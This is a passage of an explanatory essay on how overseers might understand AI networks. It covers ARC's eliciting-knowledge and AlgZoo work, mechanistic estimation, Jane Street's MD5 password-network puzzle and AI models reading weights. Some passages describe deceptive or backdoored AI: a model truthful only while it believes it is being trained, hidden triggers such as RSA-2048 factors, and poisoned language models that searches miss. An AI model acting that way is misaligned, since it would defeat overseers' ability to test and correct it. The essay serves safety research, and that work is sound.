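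Another reply is that the team can check itself. Christiano proposed having the team search for the best argument that its own work is corrupt, then judge that argument. It would do this three times and accept the majority result. If each check fails once in 100,000 times and the failures are independent, at least two of the three will fail about three times in ten billion. But an attacker who found one message that corrupts a worker could use it on all three checks, and repeating them would then add almost no protection.

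Some knowledge may also be hard to split up. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down many correct formulas without proofs, and it is unclear whether any number of people working on small steps could have known what he knew at the time.

Christiano and colleagues raise a further difficulty in the vault report, which arises even if amplification works as intended and the assistants are honest. The team learns by methods people can follow, such as experiments and arguments. The predictor's training isn't restricted to such methods, so it may produce some knowledge with far less computation. For example, training a network to predict how a protein folds might take much less computation than training one that can also explain why. The team would then know less than the predictor it oversees, unless developers could give the team far more resources.

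### What overseers could do without a solution

In 2021 Christiano estimated the chance that the problem can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%. In the meantime, he and his colleagues suggest training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that gets a hard case wrong will most likely give the reassuring answer a person would have given, so one report of tampering should count for more than many reports of no tampering. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

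The suggestion is sensible, but it works only if at least one reporter translates honestly in the case that matters. Christiano and colleagues also thought these methods would almost certainly break down for large models that do their own learning or planning while they run.

### The vault on the four questions

An overseer who runs the predictor on a plan learns exactly what the predictor will output, but not what the plan will do to the diamond.

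For plans that nobody has run, the overseer depends on the reporter. Its record on simple plans is weak evidence about complicated ones.

White-box access is most useful for investigating causes. If the overseer suspects that certain activations represent a screen in front of the camera, they can overwrite those activations and run the predictor again on plan B. If the predicted video now showed an empty pedestal, that would support the suspicion. But the overseer would first have to think of the possibility of a screen, and then find the activations that represent it among all the others.

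Even an honest reporter would reveal an unsuspected danger only if someone asked a question that touched on it. Christiano and colleagues deliberately limit the problem to questions about things people already understand. For example, they would accept "chance" as the reporter's explanation for why a man said "7" when asked for a random number, even if tiny machines in his brain made him say it. They hope that answers to plain questions, such as whether people are alive and well, will be enough to keep people safe while they learn to ask better ones.

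## A 432-parameter network that researchers could not fully explain

The vault's predictor is imaginary, so nobody can test a method of reading it. ARC has also tried to explain small, real networks. Its *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Each performs a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into another with 432 parameters but could not fully explain its accuracy.

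A person can run the 432-parameter network by hand in a little over an hour and a half, doing about 5,800 multiplications and additions at one per second. That arguably meets Lipton's standard of simulatability, whereas a large language model would take thousands of years per token. So the size of the computation doesn't explain why people don't fully understand this network.

### How the networks work

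The networks that ARC studied most are recurrent, meaning that they read a list one number at a time and update a small memory after each. The memory consists of *d* numbers, one per neuron, which all start at zero. If *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the next number in the list and *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the current memory, the new memory is

*h*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = ReLU(*A h*<sub>*t*</sub> + *b x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

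where ReLU replaces negative results with zero. After the last of *n* numbers, the network multiplies its memory by a third set of weights, *C*, to get a score for each position, and the highest score is its answer. *A* contains *d*² weights, *b* contains *d* and *C* contains *nd*. With 16 neurons and ten numbers, that makes 256 + 16 + 160 = 432.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two neurons and takes two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's researchers built a version by hand that is always right. Its first neuron adds the new number, subtracts its own old value and adds the second neuron's old value. The second neuron subtracts the new number, adds the first neuron's old value and subtracts its own. Suppose the list is 3, 1. After the first number, the neurons are 3 and −3, which ReLU turns into 3 and 0. After the second, they are 1 − 3 = −2 and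 −1 + 3 = 2, which ReLU turns into 0 and 2. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, or −2, and the score for the second position is the opposite, 2. The network picks the second position, which holds the 1.

### Deducing an error rate without running the network

The trained version has 10 parameters and works in much the same way, but its weights are less tidy. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the network follows a simple formula as long as the same neurons are active. On a graph with the first number, *x*<sub>0</sub>, on the horizontal axis and the second, *x*<sub>1</sub>, on the vertical axis, the inputs fall into six wedges that meet at the centre. Within each wedge, the second position's score minus the first's is *a*<sub>0</sub>*x*<sub>0</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>, where *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub>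 are positive numbers that differ from wedge to wedge. The network is right if this difference is positive whenever *x*<sub>0</sub> is larger and negative whenever *x*<sub>1</sub> is larger.

In four of the wedges, checking which of *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub> is larger is enough to prove that the network is always right. For example, in the wedge where *x*<sub>0</sub> is positive and *x*<sub>1</sub> is well below it, *a*<sub>0</sub> is larger than *a*<sub>1</sub>, so the difference must be positive. The other two wedges contain the line where *x*<sub>0</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> are equal. The network would be perfect there if *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub> were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. As a result, the network switches its answer along a slightly tilted line and is wrong about inputs between that line and the correct one.

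The tilt is about 1/4,096 of a radian in each wedge, or 1/2,048 in total, out of the 2π radians in a full circle. ARC draws both inputs from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero), which makes every direction on the graph equally likely. The error rate should therefore be 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured.

This calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. It also shows that the errors come from pairs of numbers within about 0.05% of each other. An overseer who expected many such pairs in real use could work out a new error rate without running the network.

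### Two tests of an explanation

ARC calls a figure like this a mechanistic estimate because the researchers deduce it from the network's structure rather than inferring it from sample runs. In ARC's view, explaining why a trained network performs well means producing such an estimate of its performance. Some estimates are very crude. For example, someone who knows only that a network chooses among ten positions could estimate its accuracy at 10%. ARC therefore uses two tests of an estimate's quality.

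A mechanistic method passes one test if its estimate has a squared error no larger than that of random sampling with the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is *p*, the expected squared error of sampling after *N* random runs is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, so ten times as many runs reduce it to a tenth. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many versions of a network, made for instance by adding random noise to its weights.

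The other test, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much of a network's behaviour still looks like coincidence. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) illustrates it with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight on-off inputs and always outputs TRUE. There are 256 possible inputs, and without an explanation each TRUE is as surprising as a correctly called toss. An explanation reduces this surprise, but each pattern it relies on counts as a surprise too:

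| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Noticing the OR gate helps because an OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. The last line fully explains the output because the patterns make the two halves of the circuit exact opposites, so one half is always TRUE and the OR gate always outputs TRUE.

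ARC says researchers fully understand a network when their explanation uses no more bits than the selection that training applied to find the network. The explanation of the 10-parameter network uses about 40 bits, with 10 for the signs of the ten weights, 4 for whether each of four weights is above or below 1 in size, 4 for which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges, and 22 for two near-equalities to one part in 2<sup>11</sup>. ARC thinks training plausibly did about that much selection, but did not measure it. The count also depends on what the researchers treat as possible beforehand. For example, counting one bit for the OR gate assumes that the only options were OR and AND, and that they were equally likely.

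### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. It has too many regions for checking them one by one to still be a good explanation. ARC's researchers reduced the work by using approximate symmetries to treat similar cases together. Their estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they understand the network more or less fully, though they are less sure than about the smaller one. They also used what they learned to build an improved version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

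The 432-parameter network is 95.3% accurate. Each of its 16 neurons can be on or off after each of ten numbers, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the researchers stopped counting regions and looked for neurons with a recognisable job. Neurons 2 and 4 turned out to keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 takes on the sum of the two neurons' old values. Neuron 4 takes on the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the list 3, 1, 5, 2:

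| Number read | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Neuron 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum (largest so far) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Neuron 7 uses this to calculate how far the latest number falls short of the largest. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the second-latest number, and neuron 1 ignores the third-latest. These quantities are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC's researchers used this idea to hand-build a network that calculates the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn, and it is 99% accurate.

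But the researchers could not match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to the handmade network's 22. They had decoded five neurons with few strong connections, but most of the other 11 are densely connected. Even the decoded neurons follow their formulas only approximately, and the researchers had no way to calculate the combined effect of these small errors, so they had no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC said that for most of its larger networks, including this one, just matching random sampling would be a major research breakthrough.

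Measuring the network's accuracy is easy. A modern chip can do a million random runs, or about six billion operations, in well under a second, and the result would typically be off by about 0.02 percentage points. But the researchers have no explanation for why the accuracy is 95.3% rather than 80% or 99%.

### Attempts by readers

Several readers worked on the problem in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found a simple formula that describes four of the neurons using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in those neurons' values, though only about 95% in some cases. The reader only partly understood how the weights produce this pattern and had not looked at the other neurons.

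Another reader replaced every number except the two largest with zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Disabling almost any neuron hurt accuracy badly. The reader also found that the network's memory follows a spiral path as it processes the list, and that the output weights convert the position along the spiral into a position in the list. A smaller correction indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

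In reply, the reader was asked to turn the argument into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. The reader then worked out which neurons stay switched on after each large number, which reduces the network to a series of simple multiplications. This was progress towards an explanation, but it still did not give the network's accuracy.

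A description can therefore fit a network's activity very well and still leave most of its performance unexplained. Jonas and Kording's search for signals in the processor had a similar problem, but the processor had 3,510 transistors, while this network has only 16 neurons.

Researchers had explained small networks before. The best-known case is modular addition, which works like a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a small network trained on it had learned to turn numbers into angles and combine them using trigonometry. ARC mentions modular addition among earlier attempts at full understanding, but does not think the field is close to meeting ARC's tests on AlgZoo. Modular addition may have been easier to explain because mathematicians already had a simple description of it in terms of rotation, and there may be no equally simple description of the 11 undecoded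 neurons.

### The conjecture that structure can always match sampling

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic method, given suitable advice about a network's structure, can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher offers a working rule that a mechanistic method must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

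The same researcher illustrates the rule with the fraction of whole numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them at random and finds 520 that do. A sampler would estimate 52%. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that even and odd counts are equally common and that one number's count is unrelated to the next's. It includes the 20 extra cases but doesn't extrapolate from them to the unchecked numbers, so it stays almost exactly at 50%. This estimate could be badly wrong if there were a hidden pattern that no one had pointed out.

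Such a rule makes more sense for a model that may recognise tests than for ordinary statistics, where it seems wasteful. A mechanistic estimator would not treat clean test runs as representative, so passing them would not be enough to give a model a good estimate.

ARC has since made progress on networks with random, untrained weights. For example, if a neuron multiplies two independent standard normal inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results, the sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. One can then calculate, without running any examples, that its average after ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 2. Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer exactly normal or independent. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) deal with this by passing a longer list of statistics from layer to layer, including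 averages, correlations and measures of departure from the normal curve.

They prove that for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small errors, one version of the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of neurons per layer. The proof covers a restricted class of networks that excludes those with ReLU, which their experiments used. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, which is encouraging because sampling is least useful for rare failures.

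*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other random problems, including one about random logical formulas. ARC also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, notes that existing methods break down as networks get deeper, and calls the ultimate goal of handling trained networks "remarkably hard". Random weights have no structure from training, so success with them gives little guidance on how to find that structure in a trained network, let alone one the size of a language model.

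### Understanding as a shorter proof

Running a network on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is, but this is the longest way to prove it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) shortened the proof by using an understanding of how the network works. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copy the number with the most weight.

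There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, possible lists of four numbers. Gross and colleagues showed that if a network gives the right answer for certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers, it must also give the right answer for more complicated lists made from them. Checking only the simpler lists, and assuming the worst about the order of the numbers, made the proof about four million times shorter. Other proofs also replaced parts of the network with simple approximations and assumed the worst about whatever the approximations left out.

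| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler lists | About 34 million | At least 95.3% |
| Use approximations as well | About 2 million | At least 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the shorter proofs guarantee less of that accuracy. Understanding the network also improves the guarantee when proof length stays about the same. When the researchers left out a trick that relied on knowing which parts of the network vary little, the guarantee in the last row fell from 70.2% to 34.9% with about the same number of operations. In some other short proofs, a similar omission reduced the guarantee to almost zero.

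The main obstacle was that small errors could combine. Gross and colleagues approximated several connected sets of weights separately, and each approximation was close. But they could not show that the errors would not reinforce one another, so they had to assume the worst case. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Larger networks have many more places where this can happen.

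ARC concludes that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because a proof has to rule out every unlikely way parts might interact. It prefers to assume that there is no hidden structure until someone finds some. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but 1/10 is clearly the best estimate. An ARC researcher applied this approach to the same task of finding the largest number, and the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. But the estimates may be wrong if a network does contain hidden structure, such as a deliberately hidden trigger. ARC hopes to record structure as training creates it, so that it doesn't have to find everything in the finished weights.

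A proof can also give certainty without giving anyone much understanding. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that a 76,000-line version, posted five days after the first, also passed checks. At 100 lines an hour, a person would need about 85 working years to read the first version and about five months to read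 the second. Both prove the theorem, but only the second is short enough for one person to study. An overseer could likewise rely on an unreadable proof that a model never deceives anyone. But mathematicians already had an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis, whereas someone would first have to define deception precisely enough for a computer to check.

### Whether overseers need so much

A fair objection is that nobody needs to explain every percentage point of a network's accuracy to use it safely. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute, disagree about whether to aim for full explanations or for partial ones that help with practical problems. To tell whether a model is lying, an overseer might need to find only the few activations that distinguish lies from mistakes. Engineers also rely on materials whose strength they have measured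 but cannot deduce from atomic physics.

ARC partly agrees. It says partial success could be useful, and it cares more about estimating rare failures than about understanding for its own sake. It defends studying small networks because language models can easily do the same tasks, so anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely should be able to explain a network that does only one of them. This is a good reply to researchers who want complete explanations, but it doesn't show that overseers need them.

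*Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, replies more directly that if people do not know why a network works, they cannot tell which changes in its inputs would make it fail. A model might tell the truth only while it believes it is in training, and its training record would look the same as that of a model that always tells the truth. Engineers can trust measurements of steel because steel does not behave differently when tested. The essay estimates a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's work as a backup for that case. It gives ARC only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

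These odds support working on full explanations, but they also mean overseers should not wait for them. Partial explanations are enough when an overseer knows which danger to look for and can check the result independently. They are much weaker evidence that a model has no other dangerous behaviour, because that claim also covers the parts nobody has explained.

Even if ARC's approach succeeded completely, people might not understand the model. ARC calls the approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability", because it wants an algorithm that produces good estimates without requiring a person to follow the reasoning. An overseer would have a trustworthy estimate of how often the model fails but might still be unable to explain in words what the model does. ARC would also need a precise definition of failure and a description of the inputs people will actually send,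 and it has spent little time on either.

### The small networks on the four questions

Running any of these networks on a list gives its output for that list. For the larger networks, running them is also still the best way to find out how often they are right.

The deduction about the 10-parameter network covers every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has run. The 432-parameter network's measured accuracy of 95.3% holds only for lists drawn in the same way as the test lists. If the numbers were usually close together, or always negative, someone would have to measure the accuracy again.

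The analysis of the 10-parameter network also shows how to repair it, by making the two nearly equal coefficients exactly equal. For the 432-parameter network, ARC's researchers could build a more accurate replacement, but they did not understand how the existing network works well enough to say which of its weights to change.

These networks are harmless, but one could still be consistently wrong about some rare kind of list. In the 10-parameter network, examining the six wedges would reveal any such error, because they cover every input. In the 432-parameter network, the error could depend on the 11 neurons that ARC's researchers did not decode, and a million random runs might not include a list that revealed it.

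## A network built to compute a hash function

ARC's researchers could not fully explain a trained network with 432 parameters. A university student called Alex did much better with a far larger network that people had designed by hand. He worked out what its neurons were for and how it reached its output, but for days he could not find an input that produced the output he wanted.

In February 2025 the trading firm Jane Street published the network as a puzzle, with all its weights, and asked readers what it did. The one example was the input "vegetable dog", which gives an output of 0, as does almost every other input. The designers made sure that following gradients would not lead to an input with a different output, so readers would have to work out how the network computes. Jane Street was not sure that anyone could solve the puzzle, and later published an account of how a solver named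 Alex did.

### What the last two layers do

Alex first noticed that all the weights were whole numbers. Training adjusts weights by tiny amounts and would almost never leave them all whole, so somebody must have chosen them. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), a later solution by someone else, reports that the network has 2,721 layers of weights and accepts up to 55 characters of text.

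Jane Street had suggested starting with the last two layers. The second-to-last has 48 neurons in three groups of 16, and each group receives the same 16 bytes (whole numbers from 0 to 255). The groups differ only in their biases, which are fixed numbers that a layer adds to its sums. If *v* is one of the incoming bytes and *x* is a value stored in the biases, the three groups calculate *v* − *x* − 1, *v* − *x* and *v* − *x* + 1, then apply ReLU. The last layer combines the results:

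ReLU(*v* − *x* − 1) − 2 ReLU(*v* − *x*) + ReLU(*v* − *x* + 1)

The first stored value is 199, which gives:

| Incoming byte *v* | ReLU(*v* − 200) | ReLU(*v* − 199) | ReLU(*v* − 198) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 199 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 |
| 203 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 − 8 + 5 = 0 |

The expression is 1 if the byte equals the stored value and 0 otherwise. The last layer adds the results for all 16 bytes and subtracts 15. The total is 1 if every byte matches. Otherwise it is 0 or negative, and ReLU outputs 0.

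The network is a kind of password check. Anyone can read the 16 stored values from the biases, but they are not the password, because the other 2,719 layers turn the text into 16 new bytes before the network compares them with the stored values.

### Searching without a theory

Alex spent hours tracing connections through those layers but couldn't make sense of any part of them. He then rewrote the network as a long list of equations and conditions, and used a solver program to search for an input that satisfied them all and made the network output 1. The program ran for a long time without finishing.

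He tried to make the problem smaller. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the neurons only passed a number on unchanged, so he merged them with the neurons they copied. This and similar steps cut the network from about 2 million neurons to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish. Next he worked out the largest value each neuron could reach. Many could only be 0 or 1, so he switched to a SAT solver, which looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a set of logical conditions. In a day it reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000, but then it made no further progress.

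He reasoned from these failures that if the puzzle had a solution that no search could find, the designers had probably used a function that is hard to reverse. Hash functions are the usual examples. A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a string of bits of fixed length, called its hash. Computing the hash is easy, but nobody should be able to work back from a hash to a text that produces it.

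The widths of the layers also repeated in a regular cycle, as they would if the network did the same computation over and over. Alex asked ChatGPT for common hash functions and used ordinary programs to calculate several of them for the same texts. Only the MD5 results matched the numbers in the second-to-last layer.

*The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm* (Rivest, 1992) describes how MD5 computes a hash. MD5 adds padding and a record of the text's length, which makes one 512-bit block if the text has at most 55 characters. It divides the block into 16 pieces and mixes them one at a time into four running numbers, over 64 steps, so each piece is used four times. The final four numbers form the 128-bit (16-byte) hash. Each step is simple arithmetic and logic, but someone working backwards who chooses a piece to make one step come out right also changes the three other steps that use it.

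This explains why the SAT solver stalled. Alex had given it all 64 steps of MD5. *Preimage attacks on round-reduced MD5, SHA-1, and SHA-256* (Zaikin, 2026) reports using such a solver to reverse a version of MD5 with only the first 29 steps, one more than the previous record, set in 2012.

### Knowing the mechanism but not the input

A few matching hashes did not prove that the network always computes MD5, and Alex noticed that its hashes were wrong for texts longer than 32 characters. He hoped this was a deliberate weakness and spent two days matching the network's neurons to the variables in a standard MD5 program until he found where the two diverged.

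The fault was in the first seven layers, which record the text's length in bits. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits. MD5 writes 384 as the bytes 128 and 1, which stand for 128 + 1 × 256. The network put the whole 384 in the first byte. Alex wrote a version of MD5 with the same mistake, but it looked just as hard to reverse. When he told Jane Street what he had found, he learned that the bug was an accident.

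By then he could explain how the network turned any text into an output. He also knew that the winning text's MD5 hash had to equal the 16 stored bytes, but he could not name a text with that hash.

There are 2<sup>128</sup> possible hashes, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and Rivest conjectured that finding a text with a given hash takes about that many operations. *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms* (Turner and Chen, 2011) cites an attack that needs 2<sup>123.4</sup> operations, about 24 times fewer. At a trillion operations a second, that attack would still take about 440 quadrillion years. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved on the earlier theoretical attacks. Cryptographers consider MD5 broken for some purposes because an ordinary computer can find two texts with the same hash in seconds.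 But that attacker can choose both texts, whereas Alex had to match a hash that somebody else had chosen.

Alex found the answer from hints unrelated to how the network computes. "Vegetable dog" and other clues in the puzzle suggested two lowercase English words separated by a space. A list of 10,000 words gives 100 million pairs, which a computer that calculates a million hashes a second can check in under two minutes. A list of 100,000 words gives 10 billion pairs, which would take less than three hours. Alex had already tried pairs of the 10,000 most popular words without success. With a larger list he found "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton.

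Alex's first attempt shows how people who test AI systems can miss a trigger. He had the right function, stored hash and idea about the input, but got 100 million negative results because his word list was too short. An auditor might reasonably have stopped there and reported that the network had no trigger of that kind.

Near misses would not have helped him either, because "Bitter Lesson" and "the bitter lesson" both fail without any sign of how close they are. Other inputs almost certainly pass, although *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* calls "bitter lesson" the only one that does. There are about 2 × 10<sup>59</sup> strings of 30 printable characters, far more than there are possible MD5 hashes. If MD5 spreads them roughly evenly, about 600 quintillion of them also pass. An overseer can be nearly sure that these inputs exist without being able to find one.

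### Whether trained networks have the same problem

Jane Street's designers chose MD5 because it is hard to reverse, but nobody chooses a trained network's weights for that reason. Training also works by small improvements, and it has none to make when a check scores a near miss the same as any other failure. The puzzle is therefore a poor guide to how often hard-to-find triggers arise without being designed. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* similarly calls it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the cryptographic constructions used in proofs about hidden triggers.

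A trained network can have a trigger that overseers cannot find even if it contains no hash function. Christiano imagines an agent that misbehaves once it sees the factors of RSA-2048. The agent only has to multiply two numbers and compare the result, but finding the factors is hard. Researchers have also planted triggers deliberately by poisoning language models. Theoretical work shows that, in the worst case, even someone who has the weights may have no feasible way to detect a hidden trigger. ARC argues that most trained networks are already obscure to the people studying them, whether or not anyone intended it.

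Experiments on ordinary language models suggest that a similar but much smaller gap exists. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied three small models with one, two and four layers. They ran about 4 billion random inputs through each model to find tokens that it output between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They then tested whether various methods could estimate those frequencies from 65,536 runs, in which random sampling would probably not produce the token even once.

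One approach used gradients to search for inputs that favour the rare token, then corrected the estimate to account for searching where the token was more likely. It did best overall, but it needs to find at least one input that produces the token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest tokens, one such method often finds none and estimates the probability as zero. The other approach recorded activations or outputs on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from their distribution to the rare case. It was less accurate than searching but better than random sampling. It is still worth developing because it could warn overseers that a bad output is possible when they can't find an input that causes it.

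These tokens were rare but harmless, and a few billion runs were enough to find them, whereas no realistic number of random runs would find Jane Street's phrase. The results are evidence that searches can miss rare behaviour in models nobody designed to hide it, but not that ordinary training produces triggers as well hidden as a password.

Overseers of a trained model may also have information that Alex lacked. ARC points out that they can observe the whole training process as well as the finished weights, and that this might make detection feasible where the weights alone are not enough. Similarly, anyone who had watched Jane Street's staff calculate the stored hash would have known the phrase. Information about training helps only if the overseers trained the model themselves or can trust the trainers' records.

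### The hash network on the four questions

Running the network on a text shows whether it outputs 0 or 1. Once Alex had recognised MD5, he could use an ordinary program to get the same answer for a short text.

An overseer who knows the mechanism can also draw conclusions about inputs that nobody has run. A random string has a chance of about 1 in 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> of making the network output 1, a rate too low to establish with any feasible number of test runs. But the overseer still wouldn't know which inputs make the network output 1, so knowing how a system works does not guarantee finding the input on which it misbehaves.

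The question about causes has a complete answer, which is useful even though the search for the phrase failed. Without knowing the phrase, an overseer could change the last layer to subtract 16 instead of 15. The total could then never be more than zero, so no text would give 1. They could also make the output 1 by putting the 16 stored values directly into the second-to-last layer. If a check like this unlocked harmful behaviour in an AI, overseers could see the behaviour and disable it without finding the trigger.

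They could do this only if the check were as easy to isolate as it is here. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how trained models compute, notes that explanations often identify one internal cause of a behaviour and miss others. Even when researchers confirm that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour, changing the mechanism may not reliably control the behaviour.

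The network had a bug with long texts that its designers did not know about and nobody had thought to test for. Alex could recognise it because MD5 specifies the correct hash for every text. Overseers of a language model have no specification that gives the correct reply to every request.

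## AI models that read another network's weights

Alex took days to work out what Jane Street's network computed, and an overseer with many networks to check might prefer to give that work to an AI. In November, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra can do this work for small networks. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave Astra the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network as plain text and asked which game the network played. Astra, which had no tools and could not run the network, answered Breakout with 99% confidence. The researchers call the wider ability weight-space programming, which also includes repairing networks and writing new ones by choosing their weights directly.

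Unlike Searle's man, Astra learned roughly what a network was for, and did so without running it. Reading weights would be valuable to overseers because the weights determine what the network does with every input, while a run covers only one. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* argues that an AI able to read weights could in principle reveal behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. It also points out that the language model Llama-3.1-8B has eight billion weights but can take in only 131,072 tokens at once, so at one token per weight it could read only 0.0016% of a model its own size.

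### Reading, calculating and running

Astra read raw numbers without tools in only three of the eight MIT experiments, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In four others it wrote Python programs to analyse or build networks, and in three of those four it could also run the network at some stage. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, calls the report misleading because it presents the results obtained without tools together with results that used different techniques.

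The best-known result depended on running the model that Astra edited. Astra raised the mathematics score of a Qwen language model with 800 million weights from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of them. Astra's prompt mentioned that the model might get stuck repeating itself, and Astra confirmed this by looking at the model's answers. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) explains that Astra then wrote short texts with and without repetition, used them to find a pattern of activations that goes with looping, and edited the weights to counteract it. Researchers already used this technique, called activation steering.

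In an experiment reported in *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026), Astra had to identify which of two small language models was sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights, even with Python. When it could also see which words the models attended to in texts it chose, it was right for all three pairs. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that running the models helped.

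An AI can still learn a lot about a network by doing calculations on its weights without running it. In three other small language models, Astra used Python to find the parts that copy earlier text, and its list matched direct measurements exactly. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) sets ten tasks in which an AI may analyse a network's weights numerically but may not run the network. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744.

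### Naming games from the first layer

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the tool-free experiments in three days at the Alan Turing Institute. They showed Astra and Opus 5.5 each of four game-playing networks three times, and each model named the right game in all 12 of its trials. When they shuffled the weights within each layer, neither model did better than chance, so the correct answers had come from the arrangement of the weights.

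Smaller models are less reliable than single demonstrations suggest. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got the right answer for three games out of three from a model running on a laptop, which took 46 to 65 minutes per game. Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 132 times, and it was right in 50 of them (38%). With shuffled weights, it was right in 17 of 116 trials (15%).

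Most of the information about the game is in the first layer. The network receives five 10-by-10 grids, labelled for the player, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Each of these 500 inputs has 32 weights, so the first layer contains 16,000 of the network's 17,253 parameters. Training hardly changes the weights of a grid cell that is always empty, and they stay small, so the large weights show where each kind of object appeared.

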